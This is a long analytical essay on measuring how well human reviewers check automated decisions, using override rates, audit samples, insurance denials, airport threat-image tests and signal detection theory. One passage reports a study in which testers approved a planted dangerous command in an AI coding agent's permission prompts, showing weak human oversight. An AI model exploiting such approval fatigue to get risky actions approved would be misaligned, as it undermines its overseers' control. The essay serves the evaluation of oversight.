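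A high match rate need not mean that validators defer to the tool. Two competent assessments of the same evidence should often agree, and Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts. He also reports that it tends to be more lenient than prison officials. Some officials may therefore be deferring if, working alone, they would have given more prisoners a high risk level. Comparing their initial judgements with their final ones would show whether they are, but that requires them to record a view before they see the tool's.

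Reviewers can also easily agree with a tool when nearly everyone falls into one category. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, tested the tool's short screening version on the risk that a prisoner would break the terms of their sentence. That version rates the risk as either high or low. About 0.5% of prisoners broke the terms in the period measured, and the tool had rated none of them high. It had wrongly rated 3.6% of the others high.

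In a group of 1,000, this amounts to five prisoners who break the terms, all rated low, and about 36 who don't but are rated high. The tool is therefore wrong about 41 people and right in 96% of cases. If a validator corrected all 36 false alarms and changed nothing else, the override rate would be 3.6% and the catch rate 88%, but the review would have missed all five prisoners who went on to break the terms. The overall figures combine two kinds of error with very different consequences.

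This validator is hypothetical, because the audit examined the algorithm's ratings rather than what staff did with them. A high rating on the screening version also normally leads to a fuller assessment, which identified 44% of those who broke the terms.

### Drug alerts and the opposite problem

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous doses and drugs that interact badly. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The review is two decades old and the software has changed, so the figures are a poor guide to hospitals today, but they are still a good example of how misleading a high override rate can be.

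A doctor who sees a drug alert has already chosen the drug. Accepting the alert means finding an alternative, while overriding it may take only a click and perhaps a brief reason. In a benefits office, disagreeing with the computer usually takes more effort than agreeing. Equally tired staff could therefore produce an override rate near 100% for drug alerts and near zero in the benefits office.

Many overrides may also be correct. Software that warns about every possible drug interaction will interrupt a doctor over a combination that the patient has taken safely for years. If 70% of alerts are inappropriate and doctors override 90% of all alerts, most of the overrides may be right, but doctors must be dismissing at least 20 justified alerts for every 100 issued. Doctors who see mostly pointless warnings may stop reading them, which hospital researchers call alert fatigue. Telling these doctors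 to override less would not help much unless someone also removed the pointless alerts.

### Breaking the rate down

An agency can learn more from the same logs by breaking them down by reviewer. Suppose ten reviewers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned recommendations, about 80 of which are wrong. If each reviewer overrides 20, together they must miss at least 600 errors.

Now suppose one reviewer made all 200 overrides. The other nine accepted all 720 wrong recommendations they received. The tenth received only 80 wrong ones, so at least 120 of that person's overrides were mistakes. The office therefore ends up with at least 840 errors, compared with 800 without any review, even though the total override rate is still 2%. The agency can work this out without reopening a file.

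The calculation depends on random assignment. If a manager gives the hardest cases to the most experienced reviewer, that person may have good reason to override more often than others. An agency that doesn't assign cases randomly can compare reviewers only after adjusting for differences in their cases, which is difficult if nobody knows the error rate for each type of case.

The direction of overrides matters because errors against a person and errors in their favour do different harm. Suppose that 500 of the 800 wrong recommendations would stop a payment to an eligible claimant and 300 would pay someone ineligible. If all 200 overrides turn a payment into a refusal, all 500 eligible claimants still lose the money. A separate override rate for each direction would show this. It would also have shown the neglect of low-scoring candidates that the ICO found in recruitment.

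Breaking the override rate down by type of case or group of people can show where reviewers should be intervening but aren't. Dribia Data Research found that RisCanvi's screening version missed a larger share of self-harm cases among women, foreigners and prisoners under 30. Validators who corrected for this weakness would raise the risk level more often for those groups, so if they changed levels equally often for everyone, they would probably be leaving it in place.

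Override rates for small groups are imprecise. Three overrides in 50 cases give a rate of 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) recommends that evaluations of automated decisions report the numerator, denominator, confidence interval, period and selection criteria, so that readers can judge how reliable a percentage is. An agency that compares dozens of small groups will find some large differences by chance alone.

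Changes in the override rate are most useful when tracked alongside changes in the error rate, as Ghanem suggests. If a software update raises the share of wrong recommendations from 8% to 20% and the override rate stays at 2%, reviewers have probably not noticed. If the override rate falls, the system may have improved, reviewers may have grown less attentive, or staff may have learned that disagreement annoys their manager. Records of how long each review took and why the reviewer changed the result, which Ahn recommends checking, can help distinguish these explanations.

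### Good overrides and bad ones

Two studies of real workplaces reached opposite results about reviewers' judgement. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Among managers with similar applicants, those who did this more often made worse hires on average, measured by how long the hires stayed in the job.

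The managers might have known something that the test didn't measure, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview. If that knowledge had usually been reliable, the managers who relied on it most should have done at least as well as the others. Hoffman, Kahn and Li conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. But length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, and a comparison between managers doesn't show that every exception was a bad one.

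*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the Allegheny County child welfare evaluation that Green cites, supports the opposite conclusion. Hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. For some time, a technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores in some cases. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

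Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's allegations and could consult records about the family, so the score was not their only information. In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differed from what the model would have calculated with correct data. The study therefore shows that staff could resist a technical fault, but not that they could spot the model's mistakes when it was working as designed.

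The hiring managers resemble Agency B, and the hotline staff are closer to Agency A. Encouraging more overrides would probably have made hiring worse at the 15 firms, while discouraging them in Allegheny County would have removed a useful safeguard. In both cases the researchers had to check whether the overrides were right, because they couldn't learn that from the number of overrides.

### Why a quota makes matters worse

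A manager who worries about nominal review might require staff to override at least 5% of recommendations, and the easiest way to comply is to override cases at random. If 800 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, 500 random overrides would correct about 40 errors and introduce about 460, raising the total from 800 to about 1,220. Random overriding makes the catch rate and the false override rate equal, so it adds errors whenever the system is right more than half the time.

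Most reviewers with an override quota would choose cases strategically, but not necessarily in the public's interest. They could change results that nobody is likely to challenge, or make trivial changes that count as overrides, such as raising a risk rating by one level. If the quota were 50 overrides per 1,000 cases, a conscientious reviewer who had found only 30 real errors would still need 20 more overrides before the end of the month. Those 20 would be the overrides the reviewer was least sure were correct.

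A maximum override rate lets staff correct errors until they reach the limit, then requires them to accept any others, however obvious. The naviHealth targets reportedly worked somewhat like this.

Either kind of quota also spoils the override rate as a warning sign. Once staff aim for 5%, the rate will stay near 5% whether the system is wrong in 2% of cases or 20%, and whether or not reviewers read the files. Even without a quota, staff who believe their manager will judge them by the rate have a reason to adjust it.

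## Checking a sample of accepted recommendations

The log records an acceptance both when a reviewer misses an error and when a reviewer rightly accepts a correct recommendation. Nobody reopens either case, and an office that reports how often its staff agree with the system counts both as successes. At Agency A, the imaginary office whose reviewers overrode 200 of 10,000 recommendations, the 9,800 accepted cases include 650 errors, but nobody could work that out from the log. The agency can estimate the number by having other people decide a random selection of the accepted cases again. This selection is called an accepted sample.

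*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an auditor checks only some of an AI system's decisions. The auditor learns whether a decision was wrong only by checking it, and the aim is to limit the share of all errors that go uncaught. Where every decision has a reviewer, that share is one minus the catch rate. The paper assumes that checking a wrong decision always corrects it. An agency that doubts its reviewers can't assume this, so it needs a further check on cases they have already passed.

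### Drawing the cases and deciding them again

The agency lists every recommendation its reviewers accepted in a fixed period and draws a random sample from the list. Picking suspicious-looking cases would turn up more errors but wouldn't show how common errors are. Reviewers shouldn't know in advance which cases will be checked, because they would take more care with those than with the rest.

If errors are more likely or more harmful in some groups, the agency can draw extra cases from those groups. It must then reweight the results so that the extra cases don't distort the overall error rate. To do this, it multiplies each group's error rate by that group's share of all accepted cases and adds up the products. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), for example, experts checked 100 claims about heart treatment that an automated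 verifier had accepted. They found 2 errors among 89 claims drawn at random and 3 among 11 claims that a second automated judge had disputed.

The sample's error rate of 5 in 100 would overstate the rate for all accepted claims, because disputed claims made up 11% of the sample but, judging from the published result, only about 4% of all accepted claims. The error rate was 2.2% for undisputed claims and 27.3% for disputed ones, so the weighted rate is 0.96 × 2.2% + 0.04 × 27.3%, or 3.2%. That projects to about 452 wrong claims among 14,274, though with so few checked, the true number could plausibly be from 95 to 963.

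A second person then decides each case from the original evidence, without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, since either might influence their answer. The file needs checking too, because it might contain something that reveals the decision, such as the letter that stopped the payment. If the system only recommends stopping payments, a second reviewer who knows that every recommendation in the sample was accepted can infer each decision, so the agency should mix in some cases where the first reviewer overrode the recommendation.

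When the second decision differs from the first, someone has to settle which was right. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), a study of how AI systems apply written rules, three people judged 400 pairs of test cases drawn at random from 6,913 accepted pairs. They could not see the models' judgements or each other's answers. They resolved their disagreements by checking the text and the instructions, and recorded their reasons.

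The researchers corrected the errors they found, and they warn that the error rate measured in the sample is not the rate left in the corrected data. For an agency, correcting a few sampled cases usually does little to reduce the total number of errors, so it should find out what caused each error and search for other cases with the same cause. The published estimate should include the definition of a wrong decision as well as the counts and the interval.

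### What Agency A would learn

Suppose Agency A samples 400 of its 9,800 accepted cases and finds that 27 (6.75%) were wrong. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a percentage estimated from a sample, runs from about 4.7% to 9.6%. Across all 9,800 cases, that is roughly 660 missed errors, with a range of 460 to 945. If the agency corrects only the 27 it found, about 635 remain.

Adding the 150 errors that reviewers caught gives the total, and so the catch rate:

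catch rate = 150 / (150 + 660) ≈ 18%

Using the two ends of the range instead of 660 gives 25% and 14%. Agency A therefore can't tell exactly what share of errors its reviewers catch, but even at 25% they miss three errors in four.

At half an hour a case, checking the sample would take 200 hours. Halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many cases. A small sample with no errors proves as little as a short run of cases without an override. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a recheck of 40 items found no disagreements, but the true disagreement rate could have been as high as about 7%. Where errors are very rare, planting known errors in the queue is a better test.

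### Overrides need checking too

At Agency B, where only 20 of the 200 overrides were right, 8.0% of the accepted recommendations were wrong. The table compares typical samples from the two agencies.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cases in a sample of 400 | 27 (6.75%) | 32 (8.0%) |
| 95% interval | 4.7% to 9.6% | 5.7% to 11.1% |
| Estimated missed errors | 660 | 784 |
| Catch rate if every override were right | 23% | 20% |
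| Overrides that were right | 150 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| **Catch rate after checking the overrides** | **18%** | **2.5%** |

Samples of accepted recommendations are not enough to distinguish these agencies reliably. Most recommendations are right and reviewers accept nearly all of them, so good and bad reviewers accept very similar sets of cases, and the difference between them shows in their overrides.

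Checking all 200 overrides takes half as much work as checking the accepted sample, and checking 50 would be enough to tell the two agencies apart. About 38 of the 50 would be correct at Agency A (an interval of 63% to 86%) and 5 at Agency B (4% to 21%). With only 50 checked, the total number of correct overrides would also be an estimate, so the range around the catch rate would widen.

An override can also fix one error and introduce another. A benefits officer might rightly restore a payment but set the wrong amount. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of corrections to clinical AI systems, therefore checks each intervention for whether the original error persists and whether a new problem has appeared. The researchers grouped the interventions by system and by how unsafe the original error seemed. They sampled at least two from every group that had two or more, then filled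 the rest of the sample in proportion to group size. Without that minimum, a random draw could easily miss a small but dangerous group.

An agency with a fixed number of hours has to decide how to divide them between checking acceptances and checking overrides. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) suggests checking in two waves and using the first to decide where to spend the second. It describes checks of labels that a language model gave to LinkedIn records, both flagged and unflagged. The first 350 checks found 62 misses and 8 false positives, and misses accounted for most of the estimated distortion in the results, so the method put the second wave into unflagged records. When the model's labels were combined with a rule about location, the first wave found 28 misses and 12 false positives, and the method divided the second wave between flagged and unflagged records. The paper uses this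 method to correct a statistical analysis, not to judge reviewers, but an agency could use the same approach after checking a small first sample of acceptances and overrides.

### A published sample of insurance denials

The closest published example comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the government's own Medicare coverage for older and disabled people. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per patient, so the insurer can gain by refusing care, although it must cover at least what Medicare covers. Doctors need the insurer's approval, known as prior authorisation, before providing many treatments.

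For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS) randomly sampled 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. It drew 50 of the 5,177 denials at the two insurers with the most denials and 120 of the 2,514 at the nine with the fewest. Each sampled denial therefore represented about 104 denials in the first group and about 21 in the second.

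After excluding three ineligible cases and reweighting, the office estimated that 13.3% of the denials (interval 8.9% to 19.3%) were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. That is about 1,631 patients in one week. The insurers reversed about a fifth of these denials within three months.

Specialists in Medicare's rules checked the insurer's reason for the denial, so the review was not blind. When a case depended on medical need, a physician read the records. If that physician thought the treatment necessary, a panel of three discussed the case. If not, the office normally accepted the denial without a panel. This procedure protects insurers from unfair findings, but a physician's mistake in the insurer's favour would usually go unnoticed, so the estimate may be too low.

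One case from a parallel sample of refused payments shows the value of looking for causes. An insurer had denied a $108 payment for physical therapy because its software picked the wrong taxpayer number, which made the clinic appear out of network. The insurer discovered the fault only when the office asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other claims.

This sample covers final denials however the insurer reached them, so it is not quite a sample of accepted recommendations and can't be used to measure how often reviewers followed a computer's advice. It also includes no approvals. It does provide an estimate, with an interval, of the share of denials that were inappropriate. The Inspector General notes that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reviewed a sample of denials in its own audits but did not calculate that share.

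The Inspector General published the results almost three years after the denials. One woman with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan before an appeal succeeded, and no later finding could undo that delay. Sampling every week would at least expose a fault sooner. Where a mistake would do irreversible harm, the agency can have someone decide the sampled cases again before the first decision takes effect, though this also delays correct decisions.

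### When the second decision may be wrong

To count errors, an agency needs a standard for correct decisions, and sometimes there is no agreed standard. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. The Inspector General's physicians considered the scan necessary, and Medicare's rule on CT scans requires no earlier test. But CMS officials said that insurers could add their own criteria if these were based on evidence and did not contradict Medicare's rules. The guidance was too vague for the Inspector General to tell whether CMS would have objected to this denial. An agency can reduce such disputes by setting the standard before it draws the sample, and by reporting clear errors separately from cases on which competent people could disagree.

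Second reviewers also make ordinary mistakes. Suppose those at Agency A spot 80% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly object to 3% of the right ones. They would report an error rate of 8.1%, and about a third of their objections would be false. If a third person then corrected every false objection, the rate would fall to 5.3%, below the true 6.6%, because nobody would have rechecked the errors that both earlier reviewers missed. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, a senior reviewer therefore also checks a random 10% of the items not already due for senior review.

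Even that will not help if everyone misses the same thing. VioGén rated Luz as low risk because she was too frightened to tell local officers everything, and a second officer reading the same answers would probably have agreed. The recheck of 40 code-review items had this weakness too because another AI model did it, so *We Fixed the Scorer First* treats the result as agreement by a second model and not as verification. Agreement between two caseworkers who learned the rules from the same manager could be just as misleading. An agency can bring in outside reviewers and gather new evidence for part of the sample, for example by telephoning the claimant. The Inspector General's reviewers could ask insurers for missing records, but they had no way of knowing about records that the insurers didn't submit.

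### Outcomes that nobody sees

Later outcomes cannot fully replace a second opinion, because the decision itself can determine whether anyone learns the outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A lender, for example, sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. If a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation to lend, the default will expose the mistake, but nothing will expose a wrong recommendation to refuse, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay.

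A lender that judged its reviewers by defaults would therefore see only the errors that cost it money, and might wrongly conclude that the reviewers should refuse more people. A larger sample would not help, because refused applicants never get a loan to repay or default on. The same problem affects bail, where a judge who detains someone never finds out whether that person would have returned to court.

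Having a second person decide from the file avoids the problem, but gives only that person's judgement of what would have happened. A lender could instead approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. A similar test would be indefensible in child protection, where it would mean leaving children in homes that staff consider dangerous.

Another method works if the office assigns cases to reviewers at random. Suppose one loan officer refuses 40% of applicants and another refuses 25%. Their applicants should be similar on average, so the office can use the second officer's extra loans to estimate roughly how often people the first officer refused would have repaid. The office learns nothing this way about applicants both officers would refuse.

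Even a visible outcome can mislead if the decision changed it. A high VioGén rating brings police patrols, which may prevent an attack. Someone who looked only at the outcome might then conclude that the rating was too high.

### Why appeals cannot replace the sample

Organisations that decide on benefits or treatment already get second decisions on some cases when people appeal. The table shows recent American figures for denied prior authorisation requests.

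| Medicare Advantage denials | Share appealed | Appeals that overturned the denial | Share of all denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Standard requests at the largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 67% | Unknown |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The figures for all requests include partial denials and partial reversals, and come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy organisation. The nursing figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026). The 2025 figure comes from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices,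 but Gaps Remain* (2026). It covers six large insurers, so the fall from 80.7% to 67% may not reflect a real change.

It is tempting to read 80.7% as the share of denials that were wrong, but it describes only the 11.5% that someone appealed. Let *a* be the share appealed, *v* the overturn rate and *u* the unknown error rate among denials that nobody appealed. If appeals always reach the right answer, the error rate for all denials is

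*a*·*v* + (1 − *a*)·*u*

With the 2024 figures, this is 9.3% if every unappealed denial was right and 97.8% if every one was wrong. Appeals alone can't narrow that range. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make *u* lower than *v*. But others don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know they can, and many of them may have equally strong cases.

The Inspector General's sample suggests that the share of denials that are wrong can be much lower than the share of appeals that succeed. In the sample, about 13% of denials from one week of 2019 were wrong, meaning that the request met Medicare's rules. KFF reports that more than 80% of appeals succeeded that year. The two figures cover somewhat different insurers and use different standards, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Insurers had reversed every wrong denial in the sample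 that was appealed, but most of the wrong denials were still in force three months later.

A successful appeal does not always mean that the reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have supplied a missing document only on appeal, in which case the denial was reasonable given the file the insurer had. KFF mentions this as a possible reason for high overturn rates.

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Insurers in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, face no automatic outside review, and they overturned only 47% of appealed denials. The Inspector General has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers consider the first appeal more carefully.

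Differences between insurers are hard to interpret for the same reasons. In 2025, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente 40%. Centene might make more mistakes, correct them more readily, or receive stronger appeals. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so one that reports an overturn rate of 0% may have rejected hundreds of appeals or received none.

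Appeals are more useful for deciding where to look. The Inspector General found that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of all requests for skilled nursing care. Insurers overturned 97% of its denials that patients appealed. Overturn rates were much lower for other care after a hospital stay. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, from the HHS Office of Inspector General, reports 36% for long-term care hospitals, and Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* reports 43% for rehabilitation hospitals. This difference is a good reason for a regulator to examine nursing denials first, though it doesn't show how many were wrong.

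To estimate that number, an insurer could review a sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If 40 out of 400 were wrong, *u* would be about 10%. Combined with the 2024 appeal figures, that would mean about 18% of all denials were wrong, assuming the appeals were decided correctly.

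## Testing reviewers with planted errors

If one in 1,000 accepted recommendations is wrong, a random sample of 400 will contain no errors about two times in three. An agency can instead plant errors by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue, where reviewers can't tell them from ordinary cases. The share of planted errors that reviewers override directly estimates their catch rate, and nobody has to settle afterwards whether a recommendation was wrong.

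Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast tests of this kind with checklists. A checklist lets an auditor confirm that a reviewer has heard about automation bias and has a stop button, but only a test shows whether the reviewer notices an error. They warn that proper studies are expensive and need staff who can run experiments, and that their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. They suggest testing where a checklist leaves doubt. Planting errors in the ordinary queue avoids some of the expense, and airports have done it for more than twenty years.

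### False threats in real luggage

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a real bomb. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Most airports therefore use Threat Image Projection (TIP), software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted the item. If it did, the screener examines the image of the bag again without the item. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag.

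TIP is meant both to keep screeners alert and to measure how well they detect threats. The evidence is better for the second purpose. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. It compared each screener's hit rate (the airport term for a catch rate) with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage.

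Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those who did well on false threats also did better on real items. A screener whose hit rate on false threats was one standard deviation above average had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance of passing to about 85%. An earlier study by other researchers had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this larger study considerably strengthens the case for a link.

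It also shows that screeners found fewer of the real items than of the false threats, so hit rates on false threats overstate how well they detect real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) looked for the reason by showing 600 TIP images to 83 screeners. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Screeners found badly aligned threats more easily, but without them the airport's overall detection rate would have fallen only from about 88% to 87%.

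Easy bags distorted the results more, because the software often put threats into trays or bags with little else in them, whereas a terrorist would probably choose a full one. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded the simplest bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. An agency that plants obvious errors would likewise overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones.

It is less clear whether TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. Hit rates at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years to above 90%. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The study had no comparison group working without TIP, so it cannot separate these explanations.

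### One dangerous command

The closest equivalent for AI agents is a test described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before running many of these commands, and the user approves or refuses. The test examined how well people make these decisions.

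A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command and 910 approved it. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate of blocking is probably between about 12% and 16%.

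About 17% of Anthropic's testers blocked the command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Airport screeners also get worse with time, though much more slowly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which hit rates under heavy workload fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. Screeners regularly see fake threats and get feedback on them, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command. That may explain part of the difference, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

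The decline in Anthropic's study also may not be due to fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two percentages therefore compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group or say whether it chose the position of the command at random.

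The company also reports that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an approval rate of 93% and attributed the problem to "approval fatigue". The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most commands are harmless, but the result of the planted command test makes that explanation much more plausible.

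The 39% shows that users don't click "yes" to everything, but not that they spot danger better in plans than in permission prompts, because someone may reject a safe plan that would build the wrong thing. Users can judge a plan against their own goals, in terms they understand, while a permission prompt may require them to judge a line of code in the middle of another task. Developers can face dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day.

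Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that human reviewers caught few dangerous commands. It did not publish the list of commands or a full account of the method. The testers were working outside their own projects and had no files to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful, but they meet a clearly dangerous command far less often than once a session, which gives them less reason to look. The exact percentage is therefore a poor guide to ordinary developers, but the general finding is fairly robust, because even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

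The study also does not report how often testers blocked safe commands. Someone who refused 14% of all commands at random would have matched the testers' result without reading them.

### Ability and readiness to object

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who oversee AI. The theory combines the catch rate with the false override rate to measure reviewers' sensitivity (how well they tell wrong recommendations from right ones) separately from their response bias (how readily they object).

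The theory assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each recommendation looks. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some correct ones. The reviewer objects when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspiciousness of wrong and correct recommendations, and response bias is the position of the threshold.

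If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance is

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

where *h* is the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The function *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(2.5%) is −1.96. A *d′* of 0 means that the reviewer's objections have no connection with whether the recommendation is wrong.

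Agency A's reviewers caught 18.75% of errors and wrongly overrode 0.54% of correct recommendations, so their *d′* is −0.89 − (−2.55), or about 1.66. Agency B's rates were 2.5% and 1.96%, so its reviewers' *d′* is −1.96 − (−2.06), or about 0.10. If half of all recommendations were wrong and reviewers set their thresholds to make as few mistakes as possible, Agency A's reviewers would judge about 80% of recommendations correctly and Agency B's about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

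So Agency A's reviewers are much better at recognising errors than their catch rate suggests, but they object only when something looks very wrong. The table shows what the theory predicts if both agencies persuaded reviewers to object more readily, until they overrode 5% of correct recommendations. As before, each agency handles 10,000 recommendations, of which 800 are wrong.

| | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors left after review |
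|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A now | 18.75% | 0.54% | 700 |
| Agency A, objecting more readily | 51% | 5% | 855 |
| Agency B now | 2.5% | 1.96% | 960 |
| Agency B, objecting more readily | 6% | 5% | 1,211 |

Agency A would catch more than half of the errors but make more errors in total, because most recommendations are right and its reviewers would override some of them. The change could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than overriding a right one. If it does nine times as much, the total harm from Agency A's errors would fall by about a third. The harm from Agency B's errors would stay roughly the same, because its reviewers would be objecting almost at random.

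The two measures therefore suggest different remedies. Reviewers who fear blame have a high threshold, and protecting them could lower it. Reviewers with a low *d′* need better information, more time or more training, since encouraging them to speak up would mostly produce more mistakes. However, *d′* depends on what reviewers do at work as well as on their skill, so an expert who never opens the file has a *d′* of 0. Ghanem suggests testing periodically whether reviewers can find planted faults unaided. If someone catches 80% of them in a quiet room but 20% in the normal queue, the problem is probably the job rather than the reviewer's ability.

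The calculation also fails for reviewers who never override anything, because *z*(0) is infinite. An agency could avoid this problem by asking reviewers, in a test that their managers can't see, to estimate the probability that each recommendation is wrong.

To measure the false override rate, *f*, an agency also needs correct cases. TIP at the airport couldn't provide a usable false alarm rate, because many of the ordinary bags that screeners rejected contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. Some systems avoid this problem by showing whole prepared images, including harmless ones. For an office, checking ordinary overrides is usually more practical, because a reviewer with a false override rate of 0.5% would wrongly override only one in every 200 planted correct cases.

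Unfairness is harder to plant than a factual mistake because, as Langer and colleagues point out, someone must first choose a standard of fairness for the recommendation to violate. A reviewer who applies a different reasonable standard would appear to have missed the error.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An agency can also ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the recommendation. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer then changes their decision to match the recommendation. It measures how much the recommendation sways reviewers, which an agency can't learn from a log of final decisions.

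A high switch rate is not necessarily bad, since the recommendation may help the reviewer notice something they missed. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases, 80 of which have wrong recommendations.

| | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations the reviewer first disagreed with | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, switched to match | 45 | 5 |
| Right recommendations the reviewer first disagreed with | 100 | 100 |
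| Of these, switched to match | 45 | 85 |
| **Switch rate** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Errors left after review** | **130** | **50** |

Without review, there would be 80 errors. Reviewer Y uses the recommendations well, while Reviewer X abandons nearly every good objection and keeps more than half of the bad ones. The agency can tell the two reviewers apart only if it knows which recommendations were wrong, so it should use planted or rechecked cases to calculate separate switch rates for wrong and right recommendations.

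Reviewers can game this measure by entering anything in the first box and then copying the recommendation. Those who worry about appearing too compliant can instead stick to a first answer they now know is wrong. The first judgement also isn't independent if the recommendation is visible elsewhere, such as in an email or on a colleague's screen, or if the system only ever recommends one thing, such as stopping a payment.

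The software can lock and time-stamp the reviewer's first answer before it shows the recommendation. Ghanem proposes tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the first judgement differs from the recommendation. A reviewer whose first judgements match every recommendation, including the planted errors, probably either saw the recommendations first or isn't forming an opinion.

Recording two decisions takes longer than recording one, so an agency might do it for only a random tenth of cases. It should also use the exercise mainly for measurement, because judging first did not raise the share of errors that reviewers caught in the heart-sound trial.

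### How long a review takes

Review time is the easiest indicator to collect, since most software already records when someone opens and closes a case. It is meaningful only when compared with the time a competent person needs. Reading a 1,500-word file at 250 words a minute takes six minutes, not counting time to think or look anything up. To set a realistic minimum, the agency can ask several experienced people to review a sample of files with no target to meet, and note how long the quickest careful reviews take for each type of case.

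A review time far below that minimum is strong evidence that nobody reviewed the file, which is why the figure of 1.2 seconds per denial was so damaging to Cigna. A long review time is much weaker evidence of a good review, because the reviewer may have read every page and missed the error, or left the file open while doing something else.

An average review time can hide cases that got virtually no review. If a reviewer spends five seconds on each of nine files and ten minutes on the tenth, the average is about 65 seconds. The share of cases reviewed for less than the minimum time is more informative. Someone still has to check how the software records time, because a reviewer might read several files first and then approve them all within a few seconds.

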